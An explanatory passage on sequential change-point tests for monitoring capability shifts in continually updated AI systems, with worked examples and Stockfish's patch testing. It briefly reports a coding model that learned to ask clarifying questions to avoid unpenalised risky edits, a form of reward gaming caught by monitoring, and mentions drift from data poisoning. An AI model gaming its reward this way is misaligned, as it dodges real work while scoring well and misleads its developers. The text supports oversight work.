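# Sequential change-point tests on repeated capability probes of a learning AI system

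## Why does a learning system need a sequential test?

A sequential change-point test is a statistical procedure that checks measurements as they arrive and raises an alarm once they no longer look like the earlier ones. Engineers have long used such tests in industrial quality control to detect a machine's decline before it spoils a day's output. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists power networks, internet traffic, epidemics and seismology among the later uses. An AI system that keeps learning after release poses a similar problem, because its abilities can rise or fall between full assessments. Rerunning a small set of test tasks after every update yields a series of scores in which such a shift should show up.

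### How a system changes after release

Most language models do not, strictly speaking, learn after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills while it trains on new tasks. According to the paper, a model that kept learning could drift into unsafe behaviour if a malicious user fed it poisoned data or if further training accidentally weakened its safety training.

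Some products already learn this way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then reruns its evaluation suites and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. The post gives no statistical rule for what counts as significant. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed the habit in monitoring and changed the reward. In a post about an earlier model, Cursor called releasing new versions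 throughout the day "unusual", so Composer is probably an early case rather than typical of the industry.

A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia* that ChatGPT carries information and preferences from earlier conversations into later ones through a memory system built around the model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent whose model stays the same while practice trades alter its memory, its routing logic and a learned skill for placing orders. The earlier evaluation still describes the original agent, but it no longer supports claims about how reliably the altered one executes trades. In the example, the agent may keep analysing and simulating, but a human must approve live trades until someone has evaluated the altered version.

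Developers have reasons to use both routes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, notes that users want an assistant to learn a preference by tomorrow and a new policy by next week without losing abilities that its developers checked last month. Researchers are also working on ways to combine the two. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports on a "sleep" method from Google Research, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. The method is still research, not a released product, but a system built on it would change on a schedule, whether or not anyone announced a new version.

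### A cheap check between full assessments

It would be cautious to do a full assessment after every such update, but there is no time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most of the model evaluations that a full assessment requires. A system that changed every five hours would go through more than 130 versions in those four weeks.

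Signatories of the code also commit to running lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points along a model's life, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development. These evaluations need not meet the full standard, but depending on the results, signatories broaden the assessment or carry out a full one. OpenAI described a similar approach in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. A growing suite of automated evaluations would keep pace with more frequent model improvements, and experts would continue to do "deep dives". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps the Preparedness Framework in force alongside it.

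The European code does not specify how far the score on a light evaluation must move before the heavy assessment begins. Whoever chooses that threshold has to account for scores also moving by chance. A sequential test is a way to choose it with error rates known in advance.

### The running example and its terms

Suppose an evaluator selects 50 tasks that measure one ability, such as repairing faulty programs, and keeps them fixed. These tasks are a **probe set**. A **round** is one run of the whole set on the current version of the system. Delays are counted in rounds, whether the system is updated hourly or monthly. A full assessment has put the system's pass rate at 30%. The **baseline** is the distribution of scores at that rate, which holds until the ability changes. The evaluator wants to detect a rise to 45%, perhaps because the system would then need stronger safeguards. The **change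 point** is the unknown round at which the scores begin to follow the new distribution.

A **false alarm** is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and here it leads the evaluator to run an unnecessary full assessment. The frequency of false alarms is usually measured by the **average run length** (**ARL**), the expected number of rounds until a false alarm when nothing ever changes. With an ARL of 200, an evaluator who restarts the test after each false alarm will see one every 200 rounds on average. The **detection delay** is the number of rounds from the change point to the alarm. During those rounds, people are using a system whose ability nobody has assessed.

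Making false alarms rarer also makes detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see in a plot. A running tally of the evidence, with the alarm set at a value of 2, detected it 60 observations after the change. With the alarm set at 1, it would have gone off at observation 112, long before the change. This value is the **threshold**, and choosing it sets the trade-off between ARL and delay.

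### How far one round can mislead

The simplest model of a round treats each task as an independent draw with the same chance of a pass. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution. At the baseline the average is 15 passes out of 50, and the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. Scores anywhere from 17% to 43% lie within two standard deviations of 30%, so a system that has not changed at all can come in at 24% after one update and 38% after the next. An eager reader of the chart would see a large improvement. The rise that the evaluator cares about, 15 points, is only 2.3 standard deviations wide.

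Halving the noise requires four times as many tasks per round, so increasing the number from 50 to 200 would reduce the standard deviation only to 3.2 points. Real scores also depart from the binomial model because tasks differ in difficulty and grading may be noisy.

### Why a repeated 5% test fails

An ordinary significance test is a reasonable procedure for a single comparison planned in advance. The simplest way to extend it to repeated probes is to run it after every round and raise an alarm when a score at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time at the baseline. For 50 tasks, the cut-off is 21 passes, or 42%.

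Repeating the test is a problem because each round carries another 5% chance of a false alarm. If the system never changes, the chance of getting through 50 independent rounds without a false alarm is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 92%. (Passes come in whole numbers, so the actual level at 21 passes is 4.8% and the actual chance is 91%.) A 5% test repeated every round has an ARL of 20 rounds. At the pace of Composer's updates, that would mean a needless full assessment roughly every four days, and each assessment takes weeks.

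Making each test stricter would reduce false alarms but delay detection. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 50 rounds below 5%, the evaluator must run each round's test at a level of about 0.1%, which raises the cut-off to 26 passes, or 52%. The ARL is then more than a thousand rounds. But because the new cut-off is well above the 45% pass rate that the evaluator wants to detect, a system that has risen to 45% reaches it in only one round out of five, compared with about 71% of rounds for the old cut-off of 21. On average, the alarm comes in the fifth round after the rise.

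This stricter procedure is called a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, it maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. If the pass rate jumped from 30% to 80% overnight, one round would be enough to detect it. But the chart judges each round separately and ignores earlier scores. Three successive rounds with 22 passes each would raise no alarm because each falls short of 26, even though three such scores in a row would be unlikely if the pass rate were still 30%.

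### How much evidence one task carries

The standard unit for adding up evidence over rounds is the **log-likelihood ratio**, the logarithm of how many times more probable a result is under the changed distribution than under the baseline. In the running example, each task has two possible results.

- A pass has probability 0.45 after the change and 0.30 before it. Its log-likelihood ratio is ln(0.45/0.30) = +0.405.
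- A failure has probability 0.55 after the change and 0.70 before it. Its log-likelihood ratio is ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.241.

A pass counts for more than a failure because passes are the rarer result at the baseline. Logarithms turn the product of independent probabilities into a sum, so the evidence from a round is 0.405 times the number of passes minus 0.241 times the number of failures. This total is negative up to 18 passes and positive from 19.

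| Passes out of 50 | Score | Log-likelihood ratio of the round | How the two rates compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24% | −4.30 | 74 times more probable at 30% |
| 15 | 30% | −2.36 | 11 times more probable at 30% |
| 19 | 38% | +0.23 | 1.3 times more probable at 45% |
| 21 | 42% | +1.52 | 4.6 times more probable at 45% |
| 23 | 46% | +2.81 | 17 times more probable at 45% |
| 26 | 52% | +4.75 | 116 times more probable at 45% |

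An ordinary test would call a result of 21 passes significant, yet that result is less than five times as probable at a pass rate of 45% as at 30%. If real changes are rare, most alarms at that level will be false. The three rounds with 22 passes each, for which the Shewhart chart raised no alarm, contribute +2.17 each. Their total is +6.50, so the three results together are nearly 670 times as probable at 45% as at 30%.

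Individual rounds scatter widely around their average, so accumulation relies on that average. After a change to 45%, one task contributes 0.45 × 0.405 − 0.55 × 0.241 ≈ +0.050 on average, and a round of 50 tasks contributes about +2.49. This average is the **information per round**, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Before the change, the average round contributes −2.36. A running total therefore drifts downward before the change and upward after it, even though about one round in seven contributes a positive amount beforehand and about one in eight a negative amount afterwards. For a given ARL, more information per round means a shorter delay.

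The unit requires the evaluator to name the changed rate in advance, and the scores count for or against that rate only. If the true rate rose only to 35%, the average round would still contribute a negative amount (about −0.74), and the total would keep falling. A drop to 15% would make it fall faster. An evaluator who also wants to detect lost abilities needs another tally, with a lower rate as its alternative.

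### From single updates to unknown change points

Applying these methods to language models is a recent proposal. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that once a model is in use, whether its behaviour has changed matters more than whether any one answer is good. Yao Xie, who also co-wrote the 2021 survey, would score each completed interaction for a property such as reliability or safety. A detection statistic would run over the series of scores, with a threshold chosen to control false alarms under a reference regime. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article is an invited discussion piece for *The American Statistician* and contains no data or experiments, so it supports this framing of the problem but doesn't show how well any particular monitor would perform.

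Xie's setting is also harder than the running example in that her scores come from live use, where the users, their questions and the retrieved documents all shift over time, and each answer can influence the next prompt. She therefore suggests testing for a change in how the scores behave given the interactions so far. With a fixed probe set, users don't affect the scores, so any change comes from the system or from how the evaluator ran and graded the tasks. But the evaluator learns directly only about the 50 chosen tasks, not about the rest of what people do with the system.

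Three tests use the log-likelihood ratio, and they differ in what the evaluator wants to know. The sequential probability ratio test is used to decide whether one particular update changed the score, and the evaluator collects results until the evidence is strong enough either way. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is used to detect whether a change has happened at some unknown time in a series of rounds with no fixed end. Bayesian online change-point detection assigns a probability to each possible time of the latest change and revises those probabilities after every round.

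## How does a sequential probability ratio test judge a single update?

An evaluator with a new version of the system wants to know whether its pass rate is still 30% or has risen to 45%. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a method for choosing between two such possibilities, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The evaluator checks the evidence after every task and stops once it is strong enough in either direction, whereas most tests fix the number of observations in advance.

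### The rule

The evaluator starts a running total at zero and gives the system one task at a time. After each task, the evaluator adds the log-likelihood ratio of the result to the total, which is 0.405 for a pass and −0.241 for a failure. If the total reaches an upper boundary, the evaluator stops and concludes that the pass rate has changed. If the total reaches a lower boundary, the evaluator stops and concludes that the pass rate has not changed. While the total is between the boundaries, the evaluator keeps giving the system tasks.

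For error rates of 5%, the boundaries lie at +2.94 and −2.94. A test might go like this, with P for a pass and F for a failure:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | F | P | P | F | P | P | P | F | P | P | F | P | P | P |
| Total | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 1.87 | 2.28 | 2.68 | 3.09 |

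The total exceeds 2.94 at task 14, and the evaluator concludes that the ability has risen. The system passed 10 of the 14 tasks, or 71%, which is well above even the changed rate of 45%. This result is unusually quick, since a system with a 45% pass rate would reach the upper boundary this soon in only about one test in twenty. The earliest a test can reach the upper boundary is after eight passes in a row, and the earliest it can reach the lower boundary is after 13 failures in a row.

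The same rule can be written as a count of passes, which is easier to follow during a test:

| Tasks graded | Conclude "unchanged" | Continue | Conclude "changed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 passes or fewer | 3 to 12 | 13 or more |
| 30 | 6 or fewer | 7 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 50 | 14 or fewer | 15 to 23 | 24 or more |
| 100 | 32 or fewer | 33 to 41 | 42 or more |

The range of pass counts that leaves the test undecided stays about nine passes wide however long the test runs. As a share of the tasks, that range narrows around a pass rate of about 37%.

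### Where the boundaries come from

The test can give two wrong results. If the pass rate is still 30%, the test has probability α of ending in "changed", which is a false alarm. If the rate is now 45%, it has probability β of ending in "unchanged", which is a missed change. The evaluator chooses α and β, and these determine the boundaries.

Let B be the likelihood ratio, before taking logarithms, at which the test ends in "changed". Any sequence of results that ends there is at least B times as probable at 45% as at 30%. Now add up the probabilities of all such sequences. At a pass rate of 45% they sum to 1 − β, the chance of correctly detecting the change. At 30% they sum to α. Therefore 1 − β is at least B × α, or

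α ≤ (1 − β)/B.

The same argument for the lower boundary, at a likelihood ratio A, gives β ≤ (1 − α)A. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves both inequalities this way. Treating them as equalities and taking logarithms gives Wald's approximate boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α))

With α = β = 0.05, these are ln 19 = +2.94 and ln(1/19) = −2.94.

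The formulas would be exact if the total always landed on a boundary, but it usually lands a little beyond, as it did at 3.09 in the example. Because of this overshoot, the final evidence is slightly stronger than the evaluator asked for, and the true error rates in the example are roughly 4.3% for α and 4.5% for β. Since α can never exceed 1/B, an evaluator who wants a strict guarantee on false alarms can set B to 1/α = 20, which moves the upper boundary to 3.00.

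The evaluator can look after every task because the likelihood ratio remains valid under repeated looks, unlike the 5% test. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses a betting game to explain why the ratio has this property.

The evaluator's running total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio itself behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each task, at odds that are fair if the pass rate is 30%. A pass multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.786. At this baseline, the average multiplier is 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.786 = 1, so no rule for when to quit gives the gambler an expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however long the game goes on.

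### How many tasks the test takes

The average length follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected final total equals the expected number of tasks times the average contribution per task.

- If the pass rate has risen to 45%, the total ends near +2.94 in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, an average of +2.65. One task contributes +0.050 on average, so the test takes about 2.65/0.050 ≈ 53 tasks.
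- If the rate is still 30%, the average final total is −2.65 and one task contributes −0.047, so the test takes about 56 tasks.

Overshoot adds three or four tasks to each figure. A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs about 110 tasks, roughly twice as many as the SPRT. The SPRT needs fewer because it stops early in clear cases, where a fixed-length test would continue long after the answer was obvious.

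In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's has a smaller expected number of observations, whichever hypothesis is true. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result "unexpectedly strong". It means that no such test can finish sooner on average on changed systems, even by taking longer on unchanged ones.

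The theorem requires that the observations be independent and follow the same distribution, and that each hypothesis specify that distribution completely, as "30%" and "45%" do here. It concerns only the average length of a test. A single test has no maximum length, although the chance of a very long one falls geometrically with the number of tasks. The theorem also doesn't cover systems whose pass rate is neither 30% nor 45%, which in practice will be most of them.

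### Pass rates in between

If the update raised the pass rate to 37%, the effects of passes and failures on the total nearly cancel, so it has no clear drift towards either boundary. By the standard approximation, the test takes about 89 tasks on average and is about equally likely to reach either boundary. Either conclusion would be partly right, since the rate has risen but not to the level that worries the evaluator. The test therefore takes the most tasks in cases like this, where its result is least useful.

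Bringing the hypotheses closer together to resolve such cases takes many more tasks. Michel pointed out on a forum for chess programmers, in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, that the expected length grows with the inverse square of the gap. Testing 30% against 37.5% instead of 45% halves the gap and takes about 210 tasks instead of 53 to 56. Statisticians have also looked for tests that stay short in the worst case. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lists several papers on this problem, including one from 1976 in which Lorden studied a variant called the 2-SPRT. Such a test is somewhat slower than the SPRT at the two named rates, where Wald and Wolfowitz showed that no test is faster than the SPRT.

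### When the 50 tasks run out

A probe set of 50 tasks is slightly smaller than the average test requires. Counting every possible sequence of results shows what an evaluator should expect after task 50:

| True pass rate | "Unchanged" | "Changed" | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 2% | 45% |
| 45% | 2% | 53% | 44% |

The simplest remedy is truncation, which forces a decision at the last task. The evaluator could conclude "changed" if the total is then above zero, which requires at least 19 passes. But 50 tasks can't provide as much evidence as 110, so the error rates are about 14% and 13% instead of 5%. These are practically the same as in a fixed test on all 50 tasks with the same cut-off, but the truncated test can stop early and uses about 40 tasks on average if nothing has changed.

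To keep the 5% error rates, the evaluator needs more results. The best source is a reserve of new tasks of the same kind, and another 50 would settle most of the undecided cases. Rerunning the original tasks requires no new ones, but it adds information only if the system's answers vary between attempts. Even then, the evaluator learns more about these 50 tasks but little about others like them.

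The order of the tasks also affects the result. Suppose the probe set begins with its eight easiest tasks, which the system has always solved. Eight passes in a row bring the total to 3.24, so every version would appear to have improved, including one that still passes exactly 15 of the 50 tasks. Drawing the tasks in a new random order for each test prevents this, because each position in the sequence then has the same overall chance of a pass. It also means that an evaluator can't run the set from easy to hard to save money on the expensive tasks.

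### A fresh test after every update

An SPRT tests one version of the system, and its error rates apply to that test alone. If we restart the total from zero after each update, with α = 5%, an unchanged system produces a false alarm about once every 20 updates, just as it did with the repeated significance test.

Lowering α reduces false alarms and requires fewer extra tasks than one might expect. For one false alarm in 200 updates, α must be 0.5%. The upper boundary then rises to 5.25, while the lower one barely moves, to −2.99. A test of an unchanged version takes about 63 tasks on average instead of 56, and a test of a changed version takes about 97 instead of 53. If most updates change nothing, the larger increase is rare.

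Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose the pass rate climbs from 30% to 45% in five updates of three points each, and the evaluator tests every version against its predecessor, looking for a jump of 15 points. Each test has only about a 15% chance of ending in "changed". The chance that all five end in "unchanged" is 0.85^5, or 44%, even though the total rise is as large as the jump the evaluator wanted to detect. With 15 updates of one point each, every test has about a 7% chance of an alarm, only slightly more than the 5% for a system that isn't changing.

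Keeping 30% as the baseline for every version is better, because later versions are further from it. But each reset still discards any evidence from earlier tests. CUSUM avoids this by carrying evidence from one update to the next.

### How Stockfish tests its patches

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, have faced this problem for years. Volunteers propose small changes to the program, called patches, and almost every patch that affects play must go through an SPRT. The patched version plays the current one on Fishtest, a platform that spreads the games over many contributors' computers.

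The hypotheses are differences in playing strength, measured in Elo, the rating scale used in chess. For a normal Stockfish patch, the test at a fast time control compares a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists wider gaps for weaker engines, up to 0 against 10 points, because their developers can still find large improvements. Test length varies with the inverse square of the gap, so a test with Stockfish's 2-point gap takes about 25 times as long as one with a 10-point gap.

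The boundaries are the same ±2.94 as in the running example. A patch of 28 February 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), reached the upper boundary after 89,472 games. It then passed a second test at a slower time control, where the hypotheses are 0.5 and 2.5 points, after another 95,880 games. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* makes this two-stage procedure the standard for new patches. If errors in the two stages are independent, fewer than one in 400 patches with no effect at either speed would pass both.

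Chess games also break the assumption of independent observations. Some starting positions favour one side, so Fishtest has the two versions play each opening twice with the colours reversed. If White wins both games, each version has a win and a loss, and the pair says nothing about which is stronger. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* therefore treats the pair as the unit of observation, with five possible outcomes:

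- two losses
- a loss and a draw
- two draws, or a win and a loss
- a win and a draw
- two wins

According to the documentation, this uses substantially fewer testing resources than counting wins, draws and losses one game at a time. An evaluator of language models could use the same idea by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing their results on each one, so that a task's difficulty affects both versions alike.

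With five outcomes, a statement such as "the gain is 2 points" no longer determines the whole distribution, because it doesn't specify how often games are drawn. Fishtest estimates the missing quantities from the games, which makes its procedure a generalised SPRT. It behaves like Wald's test only in the limit of very small error rates, so the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The bounds are also in "normalised" Elo, a scale on which the expected length of a test depends only on the two hypotheses, not on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

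Individual tests vary widely in length. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) records one that stopped at the lower boundary after 17,504 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records a code simplification that needed 517,472 games at the fast time control. The developers use easier hypotheses for simplifications, a loss of 1.75 points versus a gain of 0.25, because they value shorter code and mainly want to rule out harm. This one passed with slightly fewer wins (133,271) than losses (133,575). Its measured effect lay between the two hypotheses, where tests run longest.

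That result also shows how patches that each cause a small loss can pass when tested one at a time. Patches that each bring a small gain can likewise fail, so as a partial remedy, Stockfish's guide lets a contributor combine two trivial patches that narrowly failed and test them together. The limit is two because each patch has already been tested, and unlimited retesting would let useless patches pass by luck.

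To measure the combined effect of many small changes, the developers need to compare the engine with a fixed reference. Stockfish tracks the engine's progress in separate regression tests. Next Chess Move, an independent site, has played development builds against one older release, Stockfish 14, for 20,000 games each. These comparisons can reveal an accumulation of losses that were each too small to stop a patch.

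## How does CUSUM detect a change at an unknown time?

In routine monitoring, the change may come in round 5, in round 500 or never. A single running total kept from the first round would preserve the evidence that repeated SPRTs discard, but it would fall too far before a late change. In the running example, the total loses 2.36 per round on average, so it stands near −470 after 200 unchanged rounds. If the pass rate then rose to 45%, the total would gain 2.49 per round on average and need about 190 rounds to return to zero.

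CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps the running total but never lets it fall below zero.

### The recursion, round by round

Let L_t be the log-likelihood ratio of round t. The CUSUM statistic starts at S_0 = 0, and after each round the evaluator computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + L_t).

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches the threshold. With x passes out of 50, the round's contribution is L = 0.647x − 12.06. The threshold here is 5.3, the logarithm of 200, which guarantees an ARL of at least 200 rounds. Suppose the system stays at its baseline for four rounds and then rises to 45%:

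| Round | True pass rate | Passes | L | Running total without reset | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15 | −2.36 | −2.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 17 | −1.07 | −3.42 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 20 | +0.87 | −2.55 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 30% | 14 | −3.01 | −5.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 21 | +1.52 | −4.03 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 45% | 24 | +3.46 | −0.57 | 4.98 |
| 7 | 45% | 22 | +2.17 | +1.59 | 7.15 |

Round 3 had a high score by luck, and the poor score in round 4 cancelled its effect. After the change, the statistic rises in every round and crosses 5.3 in the third. The Shewhart chart with the cut-off of 26 passes would not have raised an alarm in any of the seven rounds.

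### Why the reset loses nothing

The CUSUM value is also the answer to a question about dates. After round 7, the evaluator can suppose that the change came in round 1, in round 2 and so on, and add up the evidence from the supposed change point onwards:

| Supposed change point | Log-likelihood ratio since then | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.59 | 4.9 |
| Round 2 | 3.95 | 52 |
| Round 3 | 5.02 | 151 |
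| Round 4 | 4.14 | 63 |
| Round 5 | 7.15 | 1,274 |
| Round 6 | 5.63 | 278 |
| Round 7 | 2.17 | 8.7 |

The largest entry, 7.15, is the CUSUM statistic, which measures the evidence for the best-supported change point. The evaluator can compute it without rebuilding the table each time. If the evidence for every past change point is negative, they all rank below a change that starts in the next round, whose evidence begins at zero. Later rounds add the same amount to all of these candidates, so the past change points will always have less evidence. The evaluator can drop them and start again from zero.

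The evaluator can also use the reset to estimate when the change happened. CUSUM was last at zero in round 4, so the estimated change point is round 5, which is correct. The estimate can be off by a few rounds. If the system had passed only 18 tasks in round 5, that round would have contributed −0.42, the statistic would have stayed at zero, and the evaluator would have dated the change to round 6.

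CUSUM is a chain of Wald's sequential probability ratio tests (SPRTs) with the lower boundary at zero. Each time a test ends in "unchanged", the evaluator starts another with the next round. A test that is still undecided continues into the next version of the system.

### A second statistic for losses

This statistic stays at zero when ability falls, as it does in most ordinary rounds, so the evaluator runs a mirrored CUSUM on the same scores to detect losses. For a drop from 30% to 15%, a round with x passes contributes 9.71 − 0.887x, which is positive when x is 10 or less. An average baseline round of 15 passes contributes −3.60, while a round of 7 passes contributes +3.50, so two rounds of 7 in a row would trigger an alarm with a threshold of 5.3.

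The second statistic requires no extra tasks, but it adds false alarms. If each statistic alone has an ARL of 400 rounds, the two together have an ARL of about 200.

### Adding up the change points

CUSUM uses only the largest likelihood ratio in the table of supposed change points. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed separately in the 1960s, is the sum of them all. After round 7 that sum is 1,832, of which round 5 supplies about 70%. It too has a recursion. With Λ_t for the likelihood ratio of round t and R_0 = 0,

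R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × Λ_t.

Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015), in *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, compare the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to a savings account. The saver deposits one dollar each round, and the whole balance is then multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At baseline the ratio averages 1, so the expected balance after 200 rounds is $200. After a change the ratio is above 1 on average, and the balance compounds.

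In the example, the balance after each of the seven rounds is 0.09, 0.38, 3.30, 0.21, 5.55, 209 and 1,832. With the threshold at 200, the alarm comes in round 6, one round before CUSUM reaches 5.3. A sum of positive terms is never smaller than its largest term, so at matching thresholds Shiryaev-Roberts always raises the alarm at least as early as CUSUM, whether the alarm is true or false. A fair comparison has to give both the same ARL. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), CUSUM should then have the shorter worst-case delay, and Shiryaev-Roberts the shorter delay averaged over all possible change points.

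CUSUM is easier to read on a chart than the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. When CUSUM returns to zero, the recent rounds have given no reason to suspect a change, and the start of its last climb suggests when a change happened. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic has no reset and doesn't indicate the time of the change in this way, which Du and colleagues regard as part of why engineers have rarely used it.

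### Simpler charts

In the running example, a Shewhart chart, which uses only the current round's result, is slightly better than CUSUM at detecting a sudden large jump. It signals at 26 passes in a single round, while CUSUM, starting from zero, needs 27 to reach its threshold of 5.3.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does have memory. After each round, the evaluator computes

Z_t = w × (latest score) + (1 − w) × Z_{t−1}

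and raises an alarm when the average strays too far from the baseline. With w = 0.3, the latest round counts for 30% of the average, the one before for 21% and the one before that for about 15%. A common limit is three standard deviations of the average, which here lies at 38.2%. On the seven rounds of the example, the average crosses it in round 6, at 38.9%.

Xie and colleagues note that this chart is simple and doesn't require the evaluator to specify the distributions before and after the change, though setting the limit still takes some idea of how much scores vary at the baseline. Its weakness is inertia, which means that earlier poor scores can delay detection. If a run of poor scores had pulled the average down to 26% before the change, the same three improved rounds would have crossed the limit one round later. CUSUM avoids this delay because its statistic can't fall below zero.

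### When the size of the change is unknown

Both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts require a changed rate, and the running example has assumed that the evaluator guessed it correctly. The cost of a wrong guess shows in the average evidence that a round contributes:

| Statistic designed for a rise to | True rate 35% | True rate 40% | True rate 45% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +0.29 | +0.86 | +1.43 | +3.14 |
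| 45% | −0.74 | +0.87 | +2.49 | +7.34 |
| 60% | −6.06 | −2.93 | +0.21 | +9.60 |

A statistic designed to detect a rise to 45% drifts downward at any true rate below 37.3%, so only a lucky run of scores would set off the alarm. This break-even point is about halfway between the baseline rate and 45%. Similarly, *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) warns that Page's method can have almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size.

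Designing for too small a rise is the milder mistake. A statistic designed for 35% still gains evidence at every higher rate, but more slowly than one designed for that rate. Du and colleagues measured this for the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, with normally distributed data and an ARL of 100. When the true shift was 1.0 standard deviations, a procedure designed for a shift of 0.1 took 9.86 observations on average to detect it, 81% longer than the 5.46 taken by the correct design. The extra delay grows as false alarms become rarer. An evaluator who is unsure how large the rise will be should therefore design for the smallest rise that matters.

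The **generalized likelihood ratio** (GLR) is one way to avoid committing to a single new pass rate in advance. For each supposed change point, the evaluator estimates the new pass rate from the rounds since then and computes the likelihood ratio at that estimate. In the example, the system passed 67 of the 150 tasks from round 5 onwards, so the estimate is 44.7% and the log-likelihood ratio is 7.15, the same to two decimals as with the correct rate. But taking the maximum over many possible rates makes high values more likely when nothing has changed, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold to keep the same ARL.

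Romano and colleagues point out that, for normal data, taking this maximum over all sizes of change is equivalent to computing moving averages over windows of every length and choosing the one that deviates most, after scaling for its length. Short windows detect large changes quickly, but small changes take longer windows to detect. In one of their simulations, a single window of 50 observations soon detected a shift of one standard deviation but missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

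The GLR has no simple recursion in general, and the work per observation grows with the length of the series. Romano and colleagues found an exact method for normally distributed data in which the work per observation grows, on average, only with the logarithm of that length. It processes a million observations in under a second. That speed matters for server logs or satellites, but a probe set that produces a few scores a day is small enough for an evaluator to use the slow calculation.

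In 1971, Lorden proposed a compromise that searches only over changes of at least a minimum size, and only over change points since the CUSUM for that minimum size was last zero. It suits an evaluator who cares about any rise to 45% or more.

A **mixture** averages over several rates, whereas the GLR takes the maximum. For example, an evaluator could run three Shiryaev-Roberts statistics, designed for 35%, 45% and 60%, and average them with equal weights. The average is 110 after round 6 and about 750 after round 7, so at a threshold of 200 the alarm comes one round later than with the 45% design alone. The average is always at least a third of the largest of the three statistics. On the logarithmic scale, the loss is therefore at most 1.1, which is less than half a round's worth of evidence after a rise to 45%. The benefit is that the mixture also climbs after a rise to 35%.

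### E-detectors

Every likelihood ratio above requires a complete model of the baseline, here the binomial model, which doesn't allow partial credit. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) showed that the savings account works without a complete model. The interest factor can be any non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 at the baseline, whatever the earlier results were.

For a score x between 0 and 1 whose baseline mean is at most m, one such factor is

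F = 1 + λ(x − m), with λ between 0 and 1/m.

The upper limit on λ keeps F from going negative when x is 0. Given the earlier scores, x averages at most m, so F averages at most 1. The evaluator needs no further assumption about the distribution of the scores, which may differ from one observation to the next.

With m = 0.30 and λ = 0.15/(0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.714, a pass gives a factor of 1 + 0.714 × 0.70 = 1.5 and a failure gives 1 − 0.714 × 0.30 = 0.786. These equal the likelihood ratios in the running example, 0.45/0.30 and 0.55/0.70, so for pass/fail tasks, choosing λ is the same as choosing the changed rate. The formula also works with partial credit. For example, a score of 0.6 on one task would give a factor of 1.21.

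From these factors, the evaluator can build a sum or a maximum over possible change points, just as before:

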